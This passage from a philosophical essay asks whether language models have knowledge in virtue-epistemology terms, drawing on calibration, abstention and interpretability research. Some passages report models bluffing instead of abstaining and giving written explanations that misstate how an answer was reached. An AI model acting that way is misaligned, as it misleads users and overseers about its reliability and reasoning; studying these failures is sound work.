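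Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, reached a similar verdict earlier about self-driving cars. Anneborg argues that such a car's safe journey home is apt because the car has acquired the skill to drive through training, can detect a flat tyre or an empty tank, and can adapt to traffic and weather. Anneborg therefore grants the car first-order knowledge, but not the higher grade that requires reflection. But an apt drive is a successful action, and knowledge in Sosa's sense requires an apt belief, so Anneborg would also need to show that something in the car represents the road as being a certain way. A language model comes closer to meeting this requirement, because its output is a statement that can be true or false, and probes give some evidence of a belief-like state behind it.

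Other writers have found the framework useful without testing a particular model against it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) recommends Sosa's account for artificial agents and for teams of people and machines. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes competence one condition for trusting an AI agent as a source of knowledge. This leaves open whether the agent itself knows anything.

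### Which competence produced the answer

Virtue reliabilists also face the generality problem, because one answer can come from many dispositions. The answer "Odense" comes from dispositions to answer questions, to answer history questions, and to name Odense when asked about obscure Danes.

Sosa's definition helps because it requires a competence to have a basis in the agent. "Giving the answers that turn out to be correct" is a perfectly reliable type of event, but nothing in the network corresponds to it, so it isn't a competence. In an interview, *The Virtue Epistemologists* (Marshall 2016), Sosa points out that breadth matters as well as reliability, since an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be extremely reliable but not at all impressive. A disposition to answer one question in one wording has almost no breadth, so it is unimpressive even if it is reliable.

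This still leaves many dispositions of middling breadth, and endless combinations of shape and situation in which to test them. In 2010 Sosa proposed that which combinations count depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. People care how well someone sees when sober and in good light, so we judge eyesight in those conditions. For an archer, we might add a range of distances, since someone can be a competent shot at 30 metres and hopeless at 200. Perhaps obscurity limits recall in the same way. The model would then be competent at recalling facts that many texts report, but not at recalling Brandt's birthplace.

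That seems the right verdict, but the proposal leaves open where the range ends. Schoolchildren rarely ask about obscure clockmakers and genealogists often do, so the two groups may value good performance over different ranges. Sosa told Marshall that when we speak of ordinary knowledge, we rely on standards that come from our evolved human nature. These standards work well for eyesight, but their implications are much less clear for a system that has learned from trillions of words, since no person has ever had a memory like that.

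Whether a disposition is a virtue also depends on the environment. Kelp describes a disposition to believe that chanterelles are present whenever something looks like one. This disposition is a virtue in woods where nearly everything that looks like a chanterelle is one, but not in woods full of jack-o'-lantern mushrooms, which look similar. If Kelp is right, two models with identical weights could differ in competence because people use them in different environments. Reliabilists who appeal to competence therefore have a better reason than before to ignore some process types, but they still have to choose a range of questions.

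### Whether a model aims at the truth

A shot succeeds or fails only in relation to a target, so Sosa's account requires a belief to aim at the truth. A critic can object that a language model doesn't aim at anything. Talk of beliefs aiming may seem strained even for people. As the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood put it, "Beliefs are not little archers armed with little bows and arrows". Carter, in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, replies that people are the ones who aim, and that they do so by believing. The critic can accept this and still say that a model can't aim at the truth by believing.

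Sosa holds that aiming doesn't always require an intention. A crouching cat's alertness aims at detecting prey, whether or not the cat intends anything. Much human belief is similar. A woman crossing her kitchen represents the table as on her left and walks around it without asking herself where it is. Sosa calls this representation a functional belief, and it aims at accuracy in the way the cat's alertness aims at detecting prey.

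Judgment is more demanding because it requires an intention to get things right through competence. A quiz contestant who picks an answer at random is trying to be correct, since she wants the prize, but she is guessing rather than judging because she doesn't take herself to be answering competently. Carter thinks an account limited to functional aims would be incomplete, because it couldn't explain why people gather so much evidence on questions that matter to them when a hasty guess might also be right. Functional belief is still enough for animal knowledge. If models have no intentions, they can't make judgments in Sosa's sense, but they might still have apt beliefs.

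Language models would need states whose function is to represent things accurately. On a theory like Larry Wright's, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive and the noise did not. Learning can give states functions in the same way as natural selection, since it also keeps some things because of their effects. For example, training keeps the link between Latvia and Riga because the link improves the model's score.

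It is hard to say which effect improved the score. In pretraining, the link helped because it matched what people had written. Where most texts repeat the myth about goldfish, training keeps the myth for the same reason. So perhaps the function of both links is only to match texts, whether or not the texts are true. The model would then resemble an archer who aims at a scarecrow and whose arrows always pass through it into a target behind. He hits the target reliably, but his shots aren't successful attempts to hit it, because he isn't aiming at it.

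This argument would also imply that the function of eyes isn't to see, because eyes survived by helping animals leave descendants. Their function is to see, though, since seeing is how they helped. Similarly, a circuit that adds numbers lowers the loss on written sums by getting the sums right, so it seems reasonable to say that its function is to add correctly. The goldfish link is different, because being right about goldfish isn't how it lowered the loss. The link between Latvia and Riga falls between these two cases. It lowered the loss by matching texts, but the texts mostly agreed because their writers knew the capital.

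The case for crediting a model's correct answers to its competence is clearer after training on checked answers, because changes to the weights persist as a result of the answers being correct. Training on people's ratings supports the case less, since raters may rate a wrong answer highly.

Ólafsson instead treats a model's answer as an attempt to make a prediction that is accurate according to its data. He supports this partly with a list of guidelines, including accuracy, that ChatGPT produced when asked. The list is weak evidence, since a model could produce it regardless of what its training had favoured. He also accepts that good predictions are only contingently connected to the truth. If the goldfish myth is repeated in the data, a model that repeats it has succeeded in the attempt he describes. To get from apt prediction to apt belief, he needs an aim that repeating the myth would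 fail to achieve.

### Who deserves the credit

In John Greco's version of virtue reliabilism, when we say that someone knows something, we credit them for getting it right. They deserve this credit when their reliable cognitive abilities are the most salient part of the explanation of why they have a true belief. This leads to another objection to the claim that models know things. When a model names Riga as the capital of Latvia, the credit seems to belong to the people who wrote about Latvia, or to the engineers who built the model.

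The claim about engineers is the weaker of the two. An archer gets the credit for her bullseye even if a coach taught her everything she can do. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues similarly that AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol is directly attributable to the program. AlphaGo's designers couldn't have beaten Lee themselves, and engineers needn't know the capital of Latvia to train a language model that can name it.

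The writers did know it, so they have a stronger claim to the credit. Lackey's best-known example is about a person in a similar position. Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but that the credit belongs to the stranger, because her familiarity with Chicago explains why his belief is true. If Lackey is right, a person can know something without deserving the credit for having a true belief.

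Lackey develops this into a dilemma. Fiona is in Henry's position, looking at the only real barn among many fakes, and her good eyesight does a lot to explain her true belief. Morris's abilities do very little to explain his. A standard for credit high enough to exclude Fiona therefore excludes Morris too, and one low enough to include Morris also includes Fiona. Lackey thinks that Morris knows and Fiona doesn't, so neither standard gives the right result.

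Wayne Riggs, defending the credit view, doubts that Morris knows, because believing a random stranger without reflection is poor practice. Greco, another defender, answers that Morris knows only if he can tell good sources from bad ones, in which case he deserves credit for doing so. Lackey agrees that Morris must have some minimal ability to do this. He wouldn't have believed a stranger who was obviously drunk, or who told him that the tower was in France. But this ability doesn't explain how he got the exact location right. If Greco demands more, he must deny that you know the name of a woman who introduces herself on a plane, since you couldn't tell if she were lying.

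Greco, Riggs and Sosa also say that people can share credit. A quarterback deserves some of the credit for a touchdown pass, even though a teammate had to catch it. Similarly, Sosa thinks that a hearer deserves partial credit for a true belief and that this is enough for animal knowledge. Lackey replies that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows only not to throw to the other team, and who doesn't know that the player who catches the ball is well placed.

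She also argues that partial credit isn't enough for knowledge. Nolan sees what look like two sheep in a field and believes there are two. One is a goat in a Halloween costume, but a second sheep is standing out of sight behind a rock. Nolan deserves credit for spotting the real sheep, yet he doesn't know that there are two. The model that names Odense is in much the same position. It deserves some credit for learning that Brandt was Danish, but the rest was luck.

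Sosa might answer that Nolan earned full credit for half of his belief, whereas a hearer earns partial credit for the whole of hers. Lackey addresses this reply with another case, in which a student works on a long proof for several days. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds one elsewhere the next. The two changes cancel out, and the student reaches a true conclusion. Her ability contributed to the whole result, but she was still lucky. A model could likewise make two sign errors in its written reasoning and arrive at the right answer, and a checker that tested only the answer would reward it.

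Before training, a network has less claim to credit than Morris, because it can't reject anything. Lackey says she never meant Morris to accept whatever he heard, as a robot would. A trained model is more selective. The invented facts that Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted in models stayed fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world, which is a little like Morris refusing to believe that the tower is in France. Where texts disagree, the model's answer depends partly on how it has learned to weigh them, so the writers don't deserve all the credit when it is correct.

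When a model correctly works out a sum that nobody has written down before, the people who wrote its training text deserve hardly any of the credit. They provided examples of addition, but the model had to work out the answer. The credit view therefore implies, oddly, that a model deserves the most credit for answers it works out and the least for facts like the capital of Latvia, which it gets right most reliably. A schoolchild also deserves more credit for solving an equation than for repeating the name of a capital, but few people would conclude that the child doesn't know the capital.

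In another chapter of his thesis, Ólafsson tries to keep the link between knowledge and credit without denying that hearers like Morris know things. On his "basic credit view", knowledge from testimony requires only that someone in the chain earned credit by making contact with reality through their own ability. The stranger earned it by getting to know Chicago, and this is enough for Morris to know where the tower is. If we extend the view to models, the people who wrote about Riga from their own experience could supply the credit for the model's answer. We could then no longer object that the model lacks knowledge because the credit belongs to someone else.

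## Calibration, abstention and reflective knowledge

Sosa's higher grade of knowledge requires people to get things right and to judge their own reliability competently. A language model can do something like this by attaching a confidence to its answer or by declining to answer (abstaining). Researchers have measured how well models do both, and the results bear on whether a model could have more than animal knowledge.

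### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five are about European capitals, and it answers them all correctly, with 90 per cent confidence in each answer. The other five are about the birthplaces of obscure clockmakers. It has 30 per cent confidence in each of those answers, and only the one about Johan Brandt is right.

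To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

For this model the ECE is 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.10.

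The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each capital adds 0.01, Brandt's birthplace adds 0.49, and each wrong birthplace adds 0.09. The total is 0.90, so the score is 0.09. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers, but with 60 per cent confidence in each. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, even though it is no more confident about Riga than about a clockmaker's birthplace.

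| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on capitals, 30% on birthplaces | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 0.50 means no discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that any model could get an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

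Perfect calibration is therefore compatible with knowing nothing. Someone who gives heads a 50 per cent chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but never knows how it will land. The second model names the right capitals, but 60 per cent confidence that the answer is Riga is too little for the outright belief that knowledge requires. A person can also know things while being badly calibrated, as Albert may have when he wrote down 1603 and thought he was guessing.

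### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask it for a number, as in the *Fight Club* example. Developers can also train a model to predict whether its own answers are right, using a record of its successes and failures. The prediction may be a number in the model's text output or a separate score.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). They also trained models, largely successfully, to predict whether they would know the answer to a question.

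OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely before post-training, but much less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reprint the graphs in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). We should expect this change, since pretraining favours probabilities that match frequencies, while rewards for right answers push the probability of the most likely option towards 100 per cent.

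The damage doesn't have to extend to the confidence that a model states as a number. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes work in which models trained on human feedback stated confidences that were more reliable than their token probabilities. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that a stated number is only more text. It argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

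That is a fair description of a model that has only read about confidence. It is less fair to a model with trained self-assessment. In one method, called RLCR, the reward for an answer is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90 per cent but only 0.01 at 10 per cent. The reward depends on whether this model's answer was right, and how people talk about confidence makes no difference to it.

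In practice, the method has taught models less than one might hope. Wang and colleagues found that three small models, before this training, stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses to mathematical problems. They stated high confidence even in most of their wrong answers. When one of the three, Qwen3-8B, was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its confidence had moved closer to its average success rate, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

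Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 20 per cent confidence almost never learns when doing so would be rewarded. They therefore first show the model examples from the whole range of confidence. To make these, they have it attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100 per cent if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 per cent of the attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 65 per cent and the wrong ones 15 per cent. This preparation improved both calibration and discrimination under all five training methods they tried.

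Training may work partly by drawing out information that the model already has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from models' activations, but that the models' stated confidence lay along a nearly perpendicular direction. Calibration improved when the researchers steered the models to state confidence that matched this estimate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence errors, and the researchers likewise conclude that the signal was present before training.

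### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a confidence for each answer. The newest of these models date from early 2026. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and some asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

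Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 per cent confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the 15 models, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, and five of the models did worse than the guesser. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good judgement of one's own answers, so the similar scores of the best models and the volunteer don't show that they judge their answers equally well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 per cent of the questions right, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent confidence every time (0.827 × 0.173). Varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent right and could have scored 0.208 in the same way, but varying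 their confidence improved their score by 0.103. By this comparison, the volunteer was much better at telling good answers from bad ones. However, one volunteer is a very small sample, and looking things up may have helped with the confidence as well as the answers.

On the unknowable questions, the models mostly stated about 25 per cent confidence, which is what someone who recognises that she is guessing should say. For the strongest models this figure was too low, since they guessed right more than a quarter of the time.

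Abstention tests a similar ability with a yes-or-no decision. Claude Fable 5.2's results on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, 79 per cent right and about 12 per cent wrong, imply that it declined about 9 per cent of the questions, or somewhat under half of those it didn't get right. That is far better than bluffing every time, but we wouldn't call a person a good judge of her own limits if she bluffed on more than half of the questions she couldn't answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

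### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because pretraining produces errors, and the usual way of scoring models then gives developers little reason to replace those errors with "I don't know".

For pretraining, they compare writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements like those in the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. We can make any language model take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The main inequality is then

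share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of test items it misjudges − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible errors. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so V/E is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from calibrated. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

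An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that 20 per cent of true statements about birthdays concern people whose dates the model cannot determine, so it gives the right date no more probability than any wrong one. Half of the test consists of errors, so these true statements make up 10 per cent of it, and the model misclassifies them all. If δ is near zero, the model must give such low-probability statements about 20 per cent of its total probability, because that is how often they occur. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates. The model therefore writes errors about 20 per cent of the time, twice the 10 per cent of the test that it misclassifies.

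Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts there are. If many birthdays in a sample of text appear exactly once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. In their simplified setting, the error rate of a base model is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

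The proof assumes that all the training text is true, which matters for the training argument. Even under that assumption, a base model would make up birthdays, so the falsehoods people write can't be the only cause. The result also gives defenders of the argument some support, since it implies that a base model will state an invented date just as it states a remembered one. But it applies only to facts without a pattern, so it doesn't count against knowledge of capitals or sums.

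It also does not show that every language model must make things up, because a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never err. Such a system would predict text terribly, so its δ would be large. This miscalibration is harmless, because δ concerns how probable a text is, and a model could predict text badly while stating well-calibrated confidence in its answers.

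Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only a little. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

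"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how the test scores mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 90 per cent chance of being right would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from saying "I don't know".

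Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors. They asked four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 factual questions. In one version the model simply answered. In the other it answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the scores with and without a one-point penalty, and rounding may put them out by about a percentage point.

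| Model | Right, wrong, declined | The same with the comparison | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 28, 1 | 61, 9, 30 | 72%, rising to 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49, 44, 7 | 42, 14, 44 | 53%, rising to 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49, 47, 4 | 36, 15, 49 | 51%, rising to 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 30, 33 | 34, 20, 46 | 55%, rising to 63% |

The models learned no new facts between the two versions, but the answers they still gave were considerably more reliable. A process reliabilist should think that this makes the remaining beliefs better justified. Some of the right answers that the models gave up were probably lucky. The wrong answers they still gave must include many of the consistent errors that resampling cannot reveal.

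The change would have lowered all four models' scores on an ordinary accuracy test. But poor incentives don't fully explain the models' overconfidence. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but remained badly overconfident.

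### When a name seems familiar

To abstain well, a model needs an internal way to distinguish the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. Researchers have found one candidate, a signal that marks names as familiar or unfamiliar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model recognizes a name, using small Gemma 2 models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many separate features. One feature was active on the names of well-known players, films, cities and songs, and another on unknown or invented names. For example, the second responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

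The features also controlled the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smallest model declined almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. They had found the features in the base model, but these also affected refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

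Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The model declines to answer by default, because a "can't answer" circuit is active unless something switches it off. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a "known" feature that switches the circuit off. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves it on, and the model declines. The researchers got the model to state that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known" feature.

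The mechanism also misfires without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known" feature may still switch off the default, and the model then makes something up. Similarly, a person may feel sure she knows about a minor novelist until she tries to describe his books and realises she has only heard his name.

A language model can be familiar with a name without reliably recalling facts about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four small Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more, even in the smallest model. But that model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19 under the same strict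 marking. Among the famous athletes, separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder, and no method worked consistently.

The Polish models hardly used the signal either, although their activations carried excellent information about which names were unfamiliar. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer.

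### Knowing full well

In 2007 Sosa put the difference between the two grades of knowledge in a formula, which *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* gives as

K⁺(p) ↔ K(K(p))

K stands for animal knowledge, or apt belief, and K⁺ for reflective knowledge. Someone has reflective knowledge of p if and only if she has animal knowledge that she has animal knowledge of p.

Sosa later noticed that the second layer could accompany the first without guiding it. Suppose an archer can tell which targets are within her range but shoots at everything anyway. When she hits a near target, her shot is apt, and she may have known that it would be, but her judgement of the distance didn't guide her. A better archer shoots because she judges the target to be within range, and wouldn't have shot otherwise. Sosa calls her shot fully apt. Someone whose belief is fully apt "knows full well", and on this account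 the ability to suspend judgement is part of what makes the knowledge better.

The Polish models resemble the archer who shoots at everything. They may know facts about athletes, but they don't know them full well, because their sense of what is familiar doesn't guide whether they answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to knowing full well, because its "known" feature determines whether it answers.

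Competent abstention can't be enough on its own, however. A kitchen scale measures reliably within its range and reliably shows an error message outside it, but nobody thinks it knows the weight of the flour, let alone knows it full well. The scale has no beliefs, and its error message is triggered by the load on a spring, not by a view about whether its readings are right. A sceptic can say the same about a familiarity signal. "I have met this name before" isn't the same thought as "I can answer this question correctly", and the signal misfires when only one of them is true.

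Trained self-assessment is less vulnerable to this objection. Training with a reward like RLCR's keeps a state because it matched the model's own record of right and wrong answers. If a state's function is the effect that explains why it is there, then this state's function is to represent how likely the model is to be right. The state can also misrepresent that likelihood, as any representation must be able to do. The model then needs a state that performs this function well, which requires good discrimination between right and wrong answers as well as a low ECE. By that standard, the Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained with RLCR alone became better calibrated but did not acquire a competence for judging its answers.

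One might object that a model cannot independently check its own answers, since the same weights produce both the answer and the assessment. Sosa addressed this worry about people, who also have only their own faculties with which to check their faculties. He accepts that the procedure is circular but denies that it is viciously circular. If he is right about people, a model's reliance on itself is not enough to support the objection. In practice, though, an error that affects both the answer and the check will still go unnoticed.

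A harder obstacle to remove is that since 2015 Sosa has reserved the highest grades of knowledge for judgements, which he treats as intentional acts. A model without intentions therefore can't know full well in this strict sense, however well it abstains. It might still satisfy his older formula, which requires only that it aptly believe its belief to be apt, or competently take that aptness for granted.

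### Whether a model has access to its reasons

Hila argues that this would still leave out the most important part of reflective knowledge. Hila grants that language models have something like animal knowledge, since they reliably pass on what people have already worked out, but says they lack access to the reasons why it is well founded. In Hila's example, one person accepts that there are transfinite numbers because the proof has a good reputation, while another follows the proof step by step, and only the second can justify the claim. Hila argues that models are always in the first person's position, and that they have no access to "ground truth" because they depend on data that people select and can't evaluate evidence for themselves.

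The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 supports this view. Anthropic found that one path through the network estimates the total, another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked to explain its answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is not how it got the answer. But pupils who have learned their sums by heart might give the same false explanation, and we would still say they know what 36 and 59 make.

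A good reply to Hila starts from the definition of reflective knowledge that Hila takes from Sosa. It requires awareness that one's way of forming beliefs is reliable, which is different from being able to give reasons for them. Most people who know the capital of Latvia can't argue for it, but they can tell that they remember capitals well and clockmakers badly. Hila allows people to rely on sources like this if they keep assessing the sources' reliability. If that is enough for people, a model that distinguishes well between its good and bad answers, and abstains accordingly, meets at least part of the same standard. The evidence suggests that current models do this to some degree, and do it better on wholly unfamiliar topics than on half-familiar ones.

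Models also seem to have access to their reasons in some cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 to reach an answer, researchers could see it compute the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they supplied a hint, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. Written reasoning can therefore give the real basis of an answer or be invented afterwards. These results are a reason to examine cases one by one, and they don't support a general denial that models have access to their reasons.

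Hila also raises a deeper objection, that models don't understand the reasons they write down, and connects reflective knowledge with understanding and consciousness. If Hila is right, no improvement in calibration could supply what models lack, and the dispute is more about minds than about reliability.

Hila also cites the persistence of hallucinations as evidence that models lack this kind of access. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a student who fills in every blank on an exam may know which answers are guesses, and models have the same incentive to guess. But if the student had been told that each mistake would lose her nine points, and she still guessed so often that her score fell below zero, that incentive would no longer explain her guessing.

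## Intellectual character: motives, vices and responsibility

If a student kept guessing in an exam that deducted nine points for every wrong answer, her teachers would probably call her reckless. They would be judging her character, since her memory may be fine. Virtue responsibilists study such traits, including carefulness, open-mindedness and intellectual courage, and Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge in terms of them. Her theory is the hardest for a language model to satisfy because it requires a motive as well as reliable success.

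### Acts of intellectual virtue

Zagzebski, in *What is Knowledge?*, divides a virtue into two components, a motive and reliable success in reaching the motive's end. She describes a motive as a disposition to have an emotion that directs a person towards some end. For most intellectual virtues, the ultimate end is truth. An open-minded person, for example, wants to consider other people's views even when they conflict with her own, and she usually does. The motive alone is not enough. In *Responses*, Zagzebski (2000) denies that someone has the virtue of kindness if he means to be kind but is so inept that he keeps hurting people's feelings.

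An act of intellectual virtue then has to meet three conditions:

1. It arises from the motive that belongs to the virtue.
2. It is what people with the virtue characteristically do in those circumstances.
3. It reaches the truth because of these two features.

Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises out of such acts. She doesn't list truth separately because the third condition already includes it, and that condition also excludes luck. In her example, a conscientious judge weighs the evidence properly but convicts the wrong man. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The judge had a good motive, did what just people do and got the right result, but not because of his motive or his care. Smith's belief in Gettier's ten coins case is also true only by luck.

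People can perform such acts before they fully possess the virtue. Zagzebski allows this because a stricter rule would deny knowledge to children and unsophisticated adults. So a model wouldn't need an admirable character overall to know that Riga is the capital of Latvia, but it would need to have reached that particular belief out of a motive for truth. (The virtue definition in the survey by Fierro and colleagues is stricter still, since it allows no motive except truthfulness.)

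John Greco objected that someone with reliable abilities can know things whatever her motives are. Zagzebski replied that "machine-like reliability" is not enough. She denies knowledge to a savant who produces right answers but cannot explain how he does it. A language model can explain how it reached an answer, but some of what it says is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried the 1 when it had not. It is unclear whether giving a false explanation is better than giving none.

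In the same reply, though, Zagzebski says that her theory is about human knowledge and is not an analysis of the concept, and that another intelligent species might have different virtues. Her theory therefore doesn't by itself imply that models know nothing. To reach that conclusion, a critic has to add that any knower needs the kind of motive that people have. But Zagzebski also describes the knower as a conscious subject, which would exclude a model without consciousness even if it had motives of some sort.

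### Whether seeing requires a motive

If the power fails while you are working late, you know at once that the lights have gone out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Zagzebski, because your belief seems to come from your eyesight alone, without any virtuous motive. Even *Motivated Cognition in Perception, Memory and Testimony* (2004), a dissertation defending responsibilism, calls it counter-intuitive that such simple knowledge should require such a motive.

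Zagzebski answers that the motive need not be conscious or strong. In her example, a person with every intellectual virtue looks at a white wall and believes that it is white without checking further, as anyone would, but she would respond to any sign that something was wrong with her eyes or the surroundings. William Alston objected that perceptual beliefs don't follow from acts at all. Zagzebski replied that people can pay attention or think again about what they saw, and that reasonable people do so when they need to. If there are cases in which nothing is even potentially conscious or voluntary, she isn't sure they are knowledge, and she doesn't think the question matters much.

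This makes her theory easier for people to satisfy but harder to use against models. In front of the white wall, the motive is little more than a readiness to notice trouble and react to it. A model can have some of that readiness, as when an unfamiliar name keeps Claude 3.5 Haiku from answering. If this readiness is enough for the person in the dark study, the critic needs to explain why it isn't enough for the model. If the motive has to include more, such as caring about the truth, the person in the study may not have it at that moment either.

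Zagzebski could reply that the person cares about the truth in the rest of her life, and that her readiness expresses this. This is a good reply, but it makes knowledge depend partly on what the knower is like at other times, and it probably implies that a dog that sees the lights go out knows nothing. Zagzebski may accept that, since she grants knowledge to children only once they are old enough to tell truth from falsehood and want the truth.

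### No motive and no responsibility

Zharov (2026), in *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap*, uses virtue epistemology to argue that current models lack genuine knowledge. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell whether a hidden conversation partner is a person or a machine. Zharov points out that a machine can do well by inventing personal experiences, so the test rewards a convincing performance rather than responsible inquiry. He thinks that even a model trained to behave virtuously would only be imitating virtue, because it would lack the right motive, couldn't show its real reasons and couldn't bear responsibility.

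He argues that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so because its developers wanted fewer errors, not out of love of truth. Zagzebski describes a similar case in ethics, in which a seller gives the correct change without any moral concern. The seller does the right thing, but his motive earns him no moral credit.

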